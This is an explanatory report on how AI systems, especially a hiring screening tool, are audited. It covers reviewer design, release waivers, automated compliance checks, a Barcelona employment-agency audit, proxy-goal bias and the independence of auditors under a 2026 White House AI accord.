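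The employer's plan uses two blind reviewers and a third to settle disputes. If all three are equally good and make mistakes independently, they will recognise 97 percent of severe cases, and the chance of a false alarm in 300 explanations is about 0.1 percent. In practice, reviewers often make the same mistakes, so both figures are optimistic.

Reviewers may also object to something the rubric does not classify as a violation, such as the tool suggesting junior roles mostly to women. Such an objection should suspend the release until a second person has examined it, with a deadline so that it cannot block the tool indefinitely. If the second person agrees, the employer can add a criterion and test the tool against it on new data. If not, the report should include both opinions.

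An organisation can use a written waiver to release a system that has not passed. The waiver should allow the release but leave the verdict unchanged, so that the records do not show a false pass. It should name the clause, the evidence, the reason, the extra safeguards, the person who signed it and its expiry date. For example, an employer that will never see enough applicants from Group B could extend supervised use for another three months while recruiters keep checking rejections.

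The employer should rule out waivers for severe violations and legal duties from the start. A manager who signs a waiver for disability discrimination accepts a risk that applicants will bear, and it does not release the company from the law.

Stopping a release should be easier than allowing one. Any reviewer could halt it for a short time, but only a named senior person outside the project could sign a waiver, because the project manager's deadline depends on the release. If the same clause needs a waiver for every version, the employer should either change the limit openly or stop releasing the tool.

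### Automated enforcement

Software can apply these rules every time developers train a new version. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (April 2026) describes a system that stores criteria in OSCAL, a format that NIST developed for cybersecurity controls, and adds 16 fields for AI. Some record why someone chose a limit, how much remaining risk is acceptable and whom the organisation consulted. During training, the software calculates each metric, compares it with its limit and saves evidence such as hashes of the data. If a control fails, the software opens a repair item linked to the risk that the control was meant to limit.

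The researchers tested the system on two kinds of AI that the EU AI Act treats as high-risk. One was a credit-scoring model trained on a public German dataset of 1,000 people.

| Stage | What the software checked | Result | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Balance between good and bad credit | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Training data | Impact ratio by gender | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
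| Training data | Impact ratio by age | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
| Trained model | Accuracy | 0.795 | At least 0.70 | Pass |
| Trained model | Difference in selection rates by gender | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

If the age control were set to block, its failure would halt training. The researchers then adjusted the training for gender only, so the age disparity remained. Neither check on the trained model covered age, so a manager who looked only at those two results would have seen no failures.

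The gender result is also in doubt, because a breakdown in the same paper gives the ratio as 0.787, which would have failed. That ratio is based on "positive rates" of 35.16 percent for women and 27.68 percent for men. These match the shares labelled as bad credit risks in the public dataset, 109 of 310 women and 191 of 690 men, so the "positive" outcome was probably the unfavourable one. The software could not check whether the ratio it computed was the one the policy required.

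The other test system was a ready-made model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. The software produced 37 results covering different ages and genders, but the paper does not report the scores. The test therefore shows that the software works with such a model, but not whether the model would comply with any policy.

People still have to decide whether the limits are acceptable, because the software would apply an age limit of 0.50 or 0.05 in the same way. It compares a single value with each limit, without a margin for uncertainty, and records each control as satisfied or not satisfied, so an employer that wants "insufficient information" as a third verdict would have to add it. The system does not cover a company's organisational duties, and the researchers have not tested it on language models like the one that writes the screening tool's explanations. The paper's first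 author founded the company that maintains the software, although the code is open for others to check.

A modest rule for the screening tool would be to block any release that lacks two sets of human labels or has an unresolved severe violation. Reviewers would still make the judgement, and nobody could skip their review by accident.

### An audit of a whole hiring process

Even a thorough test of a tool leaves out what people do before and after using it. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. The data run from September 2017 to September 2022 and contain about 497,000 entries, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

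The audit followed seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords. The analyst then searches TalentClue, a commercial platform, which returns matching profiles. The analyst picks a shortlist from these profiles, and the employer interviews candidates and makes the final choice.

Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlisting rates for particular jobs and ages looked less balanced.

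| Shortlisting rate | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% |

In every row except part-time jobs, the impact ratio for women is below 0.8. The agency also matched women with lower-paid vacancies in 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0 percent of the matched candidates but 14.6 percent of those shortlisted. People aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force, did not appear in the data.

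The audit also showed that the agency could have checked little for itself. Analysts did not record their keywords or their reasons for choosing candidates. TalentClue lets them filter by sex and age, but the agency keeps no record of whether they do. The vendor did not disclose how its matching works, and nobody knew which candidates the searches had left out. A test of the matching software alone would not have covered the analysts' choices.

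These figures do not establish what caused the disparities. The data contain no qualifications or experience, and 24 percent of the entries lack a gender. The significance tests treat entries as independent even though the same person can appear in many of them, so they probably overstate the evidence. Exporting or cleaning the data may even have removed the older candidates. Galdón-Clavell contrasts the findings with what a "model-only" audit would report, but the balanced figure in this comparison describes hires, which already reflect the choices of analysts and employers. The figures better support the conclusion that a balanced total can hide disparities at individual stages, much as pymetrics' pooled ratios hid disparities in individual positions.

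Galdón-Clavell argues that regulators should require organisations to evaluate outcomes in the setting where they use a system, and to justify their methods, benchmarks and monitoring. On this view, regulators should not rely on fixed audit procedures. The gender gap in shortlisting shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, so the same audit would have given different results depending on the year. Part of this change came from a fall in overall shortlisting rates from about 18 to 9 percent. If the ratio between women's and men's rates had stayed the same, that fall alone would have halved the gap to about 3.3 points.

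The case for continuous monitoring is convincing, but the case against fixed procedures is weaker, because an organisation free to choose its own method could pick one that makes its results look good, just as a provider could with a fairness metric. Eticas, Galdón-Clavell's organisation, also conducts such audits and would benefit if regulators asked for more of them. A regulator could at least require every organisation to record and compare outcomes at each stage. Repeated tests will raise some false alarms, so an alert from monitoring should lead to a fresh test before anyone reaches a verdict.

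### Measuring the wrong goal well

A system can do well on every test and still be designed for the wrong goal. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe a 2019 *Science* study of an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for additional care. The algorithm predicted health care costs as a stand-in for medical need. But health systems had spent less on Black patients than on comparably ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

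Ordinary tests could miss this. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but their care will cost $10,000 and $6,000 because one has better access to doctors. An algorithm that predicts both costs exactly still puts the first patient ahead. If testers label the expensive patients as the ones who need help, the false negative rate is zero in every group, because the test counts errors against a label that is itself wrong.

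The screening tool has a similar weakness. Its test relies on recruiters' labels, but the employer wants to know who can do the job. Comparing the labels with how new employees later perform would help, though managers' ratings of that performance can also be biased, and the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done.

Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask, in every important audit, who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains and who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. Without such questions, they warn, an audit can lend technical authority to a political choice. The questions have no pass mark, so an organisation could answer them at length and change nothing. They are better suited to a panel that can refuse a release, and they should be asked before anyone sets a tolerance.

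### Who issues the verdict

A provider that assesses its own system has the best access to it but also the most to gain from a pass. Its internal reviewers can still be useful if they have enough independence and power to stop a release. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests calling a check by the product team an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise, not an audit.

An outside auditor is more independent, but the company usually chooses the auditor, pays them and agrees on the scope. In New York City, 96 percent of the bias audits that employers had posted reported ratios above 0.80, according to research that Galdón-Clavell cites. The tools may have been that balanced, or employers with worse ratios may have published nothing. A company that hired several auditors and released only the best report would be retesting until it passed.

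Auditors also need enough access to check the claim in question. Diakopoulos describes the minimum as being able to enter inputs and observe outputs. Access to a model's parameters would help an auditor find out whether further training would undo the model's safeguards. An auditor who sees only the screening tool's output can count leaks, but needs the model's probabilities to calculate how likely a leak is over many attempts.

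A regulator with legal powers to demand evidence and impose penalties is not necessarily independent. The US Commerce Department has a centre for AI standards and safety, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

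Diakopoulos points out that an audit produces information that others have to understand and use, so a verdict from any of these bodies does not by itself make a system safe. For the screening tool, the provider could run the tests, an auditor who had no part in building it could relabel a sample and repeat some probes, and the employer could make the decision. The auditor's fee should be the same whether the tool passes or fails, and the contract should allow the auditor to publish either result.

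### The White House accord's outside auditors

The largest American AI companies have promised to hire auditors but have not agreed on what an audit must contain. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed an accord with four voluntary steps, including internal and external reviews. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as continued self-regulation.

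The accord originally had no deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the six companies would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). They are also to announce by that date how they will introduce internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

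A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before an auditor has tested anything. The announced commitments don't specify a metric, a limit or a consequence for a bad result. The minimum standards due in January might fill some of these gaps, but companies are to have them in place a month after hiring the auditors who will presumably check them.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might also have helped design the controls under review, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on auditors' work. Schellman sells accredited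 AI assurance, so such rules could bring it business and keep out cheaper competitors.

*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) comes from an auditor with a similar interest and openly argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut. The criticism is still sound, because anyone can see that the announced commitments leave these points open. The critics' interests matter more in choosing a remedy. Accreditation, for example, could exclude university researchers or small nonprofits that are good at finding faults but cannot afford the process. Disclosure of scope, methods and conflicts of interest would cost less and still allow them to take part.

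Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) concludes that employers should do their own policing. An employer whose screening tool runs on one of these companies' models might receive a favourable audit of that model next year. The employer would still have to test how the tool treats Groups A and B, whether it reveals past applicants' data and what it writes about a disability, because the audit would not show any of these.
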